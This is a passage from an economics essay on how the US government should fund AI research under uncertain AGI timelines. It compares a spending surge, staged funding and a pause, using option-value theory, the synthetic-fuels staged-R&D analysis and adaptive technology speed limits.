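| Effect of the surge on the risk of catastrophe | Surge's payoff if AGI is near | Chance of near AGI needed for a surge, with a 20% chance of a stall |
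|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | 110 | 34% |
| No effect | 100 | 40% |
| Raises it by 0.1 points | 90 | 49% |
| Raises it by 0.2 points | 80 | 63% |
| Raises it by 0.35 points or more | 65 or less | None is high enough |

Shorter timelines can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a surge, depending on how much risk the surge adds. If it adds none, moving 10 percentage points of probability from gradual progress to near AGI gains the surge 5.5 points relative to staged funding. If it adds one percentage point of risk, the same move loses it 4.5 points. The move helps the surge only when the added risk is below 0.55 percentage points.

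Nobody can measure a change in risk that small. Even the total risk of 75% in Gan's main scenario is one group's judgement. The size of the loss is also a guess, and if it were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the surge could raise the risk by as much as 3.5 percentage points before staged funding became the better choice in every world. Officials have to look at what the money would buy to judge whether it would raise or lower the risk. A race programme that pays companies to reach AGI sooner could easily raise it. A surge in testing, security and safety research would probably lower it, unless companies also used the results to build stronger models faster. Two people who both expect AGI by 2029 can therefore reasonably want opposite federal budgets if they have different programmes in mind.

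### When waiting brings information

The advantage of staged funding is that it keeps choices open until more is known. The value of keeping them open, called option value, depends on whether the early choices are irreversible (impossible or very expensive to undo) and on where new information comes from.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the first problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a government can develop a valley now or wait until it knows more about what the valley is worth undeveloped. It can develop a preserved valley later, but it can't restore a developed one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that an official who ignores the chance to learn will be too eager to develop. Developing now can still be right, but only if the benefits are large enough to make up for losing the option to preserve the valley.

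Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait for better information, and it should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost.

In both cases, information arrives while the decision-maker waits. Sometimes no information arrives, and then waiting is useless. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) gives two examples that show the difference.

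In the first case, a project will pay $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal chances. Investing now earns 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns an average of 60 cents (0.5 × $1.20). The investor should wait, because prices will change whether or not anyone starts building.

In the second, a project will pay $2.80 when finished. Its first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the work. Otherwise, the work needs another $4. The average cost is $3, so the project appears to lose 20 cents. But an investor who can abandon the project if the first phase doesn't finish the work makes an average of 40 cents (0.5 × $2.80 − $1). The investor should start, because only doing the work reveals how hard it is.

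Delay usually has a cost, which Pindyck's first example leaves out. If waiting a year cut the payoff from $3.20 to $2.90, waiting would earn 45 cents on average, still better than the 20 cents from investing now. If it cut the payoff below $2.40, investing now would be better. Traeger (2013) points out in *What's the Option?* that economists use "option value" for two different amounts. The first is what learning adds if you postpone, which is 45 cents in the $2.90 version. The second is how much more you earn by postponing than by making the best choice available without postponing, which is 25 cents. Treating the 45 cents as the gain from waiting would overstate that gain by the 20 cents that investing now would have earned.

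For AI, the answer differs from one question to the next. The entries below are judgements about where the information would come from.

| What officials want to know | Would waiting reveal it? | What the government has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's price of computing | Yes | Nothing |
| How fast frontier AI is improving | Mostly, because companies are running the experiment | People who can test the models |
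| Whether a safety method works on stronger models | Only if companies test it and publish the results | Experiments |
| Whether a device can verify how AI chips are being used | Probably not | Building and testing one |
| How quickly universities can use more money | No | A limited increase in grants |

The first row gives a good reason to delay a large purchase of AI chips, provided nobody needs them yet. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes a related argument about companies adopting AI. When the technology is improving quickly, a system bought today may capture only a fraction of later progress, so it can be better to run a small pilot now and commit later. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skills and knowledge it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari is an investor writing about firms, but a public agency choosing between renting computing and building a supercomputer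 faces much the same decision.

The other rows give reasons against a complete pause, since each requires at least some spending, but weaker reasons for a surge. Fisher and Hanemann stress that even when only action can produce information, a little action may be enough. For example, an oil company drills a few exploratory wells before it develops a whole field.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that in climate policy, a government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions and can't undo the warming that happens while it waits. Similarly, a surge in AI research spending may waste money that Congress can't get back, and a pause may break up research teams that take years to rebuild or leave the government unprepared when AGI arrives. An official who counts only one of these risks will favor the same policy whatever the timeline.

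### Staged research and synthetic fuels

The best worked application of these ideas to federal research is about synthetic fuels. Before the federal synthetic fuels programme collapsed, the economist Martin Weitzman, with Whitney Newey and Michael Rabin, examined how the government should decide whether to pay for turning coal into oil. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, they argued that officials should ask whether the technology looked promising enough to justify "taking a further look", instead of asking, as they were, whether to launch a crash programme to build a huge industry by 1990.

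Suppose a programme has two stages and the first will bring either good or bad news, with equal chances. Committing to both stages at the start makes sense only if the average benefit exceeds the total cost. If the government can stop after bad news, a programme that fails this test can still be worth starting, as long as

average benefit + size of the news > (2 × cost of stage one) + cost of stage two.

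The size of the news is how far the first stage moves the expected benefit up or down. For example, suppose the average benefit is $10 million, the first stage costs $2 million and the second costs $10 million. Committing to both stages loses $2 million on average. Now suppose the first stage shows whether the benefit will be $18 million or $2 million, which are equally likely, so the size of the news is $8 million. The government continues only if the benefit will be $18 million, so half the time it gains $8 million from the second stage. After paying for the first stage, it gains $2 million on average.

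Half of all such programmes would end after the first stage with no return on the money spent, and critics would call them failures. The programmes are worth starting because the government can stop them at that point.

Weitzman and colleagues applied a version with many stages, based on the general theory in Roberts and Weitzman's (1981) *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. They assumed that $10 billion would pay for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process, and remove most of the uncertainty about costs. They estimated that the programme was worth starting even if synthetic oil was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than ordinary oil in 1990. A conventional calculation would rule out any project expected to lose money on every barrel, but theirs supported this one because costs might turn out to be much lower than expected.

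In 1980 synthetic oil cost an estimated $44 and ordinary oil $30, a gap of $14. If oil prices stayed flat, the government shouldn't start. If half the cost of synthetic oil rose in line with oil prices, it should start as long as those prices grew by more than 3.2% a year. Weitzman and colleagues thought such growth was plausible and recommended going ahead, but they would have stopped after bad news, or even if the outlook failed to improve for some time. By that rule, the fall in oil prices that began in 1982 should have ended a staged programme.

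In every case they tried, the acceptable cost gap was less than half as large with a single decision point at the end of the programme as with frequent reviews. They suspected that three or four decision points would be nearly as good as constant review, so a five-year AI programme wouldn't need to reopen every grant each month.

The second is about what the public should pay to learn. The only argument for a subsidy that they found truly convincing was that the company building the first plant would pay for lessons that also benefited its competitors. AI companies already spend their own money to find out whether larger models work better, so taxpayers have little reason to pay for that. The case for subsidizing safety tests and verification tools is much stronger.

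The model is weak when applied to AI because it doesn't consider how fast development should go. It assumes that a potential industry is ten years away and that the country loses no opportunity by staging development carefully. If AGI is two years away, three reviews six months apart would use up most of the time available.

### Speed limits that change with evidence

The same reasoning applies to the companies that build AI, for which the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo have a more exact result. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a company expanding a technology that may prove good or dangerous. People learn about the danger both from wider use and as time passes. Expansion can't be undone, but waiting delays the benefits.

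The company is more willing than the public to take risks because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know things the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks. At each date, the limit is how far the regulator would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The limit rises or stays put as evidence comes in. Below it, the company can do as it likes without penalty.

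The regulator doesn't need to know the company's secrets, because the company is more willing to take risks than the public is. If the company still chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have a good reason, such as worrying test results, and the public would want it to be cautious too.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommended a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota. The newer paper adds learning over time and finds that, of the equally safe rules, only the adaptive limit is one a regulator would never later want to replace. This matters when companies suspect officials will back down. The result also holds if extra time allows safety research to make a dangerous technology safe.

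The model has one company and no foreign rival, so it can't be used to work out how much of a lead over China to give up. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the pause demanded in the 2023 open letter looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from continued development and it caused no significant harm. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could extend, is a rough version of their idea.

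Public research matters here because the quality of the limit depends on what the regulator knows. A government that can't test models has to set one limit for safe and dangerous systems alike, and it will be too strict for the safe ones or too loose for the dangerous ones. Research on testing would let the government tell them apart.

A research budget could work similarly, with a ceiling that rises as evidence improves and no penalty for an agency that spends less. This would remove the incentive to spend money badly just before a deadline, though the theorem doesn't prove that it is the best way to run a budget.

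### How far to trust the table

Staged funding scores 65 in the near-AGI world only if Congress releases more money when the evidence arrives. Suppose Congress acts too late and the score drops to 45. With a 20% chance of a stall, the surge is then the best budget if near AGI is more than 29% likely, rather than more than 40%. Anyone who doubts that the government would respond to a trigger in time has good reason to want more money committed at the start.

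The case against a pause is more robust. Even with near AGI ruled out, and with staged funding's gains halved and its loss doubled, staged funding would still beat a pause unless a stall was more than 50% likely. This assumes that a modest research programme does some good when progress is gradual. Someone who thinks it would achieve nothing, or that other research would use the money better, would have reason to score it lower and might prefer a pause.

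Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret has two problems that maximising expected value doesn't. It ignores probabilities, so it leads to staged funding even if near AGI is 90% likely and the other worlds 5% each, when a surge would be worth 89 on average and staged funding only 60. The choice can also depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose we add a reckless crash programme that scores 110 if AGI is near, −20 if progress is gradual and −100 if it stalls. The largest regret for staged funding rises from 35 to 45, because the best score in the near-AGI world is now 110. The surge's largest regret stays at 40, so the surge becomes the choice, even though the scores for the surge and staged funding haven't changed.

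Regret is even less helpful when catastrophes are possible. If a surge might cause a disaster that staged funding would avoid, the surge's largest regret is close to 10,000, however unlikely the disaster is. But a surge in safety research might also prevent a disaster that staged funding would allow, so staged funding's largest regret is also about 10,000. Choosing the option with the smaller figure would mean deciding by a difference of a few dozen points and ignoring how likely each disaster is.

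Finally, the table treats the three worlds as fixed, but the budget could affect which one comes about. If a large American programme led China to start its own, near AGI would become more likely and probably more dangerous, and a forecast made before the announcement would no longer apply. A surge in university grants would have a much smaller effect, so a more realistic table would have separate rows for a race programme and a surge in public research.
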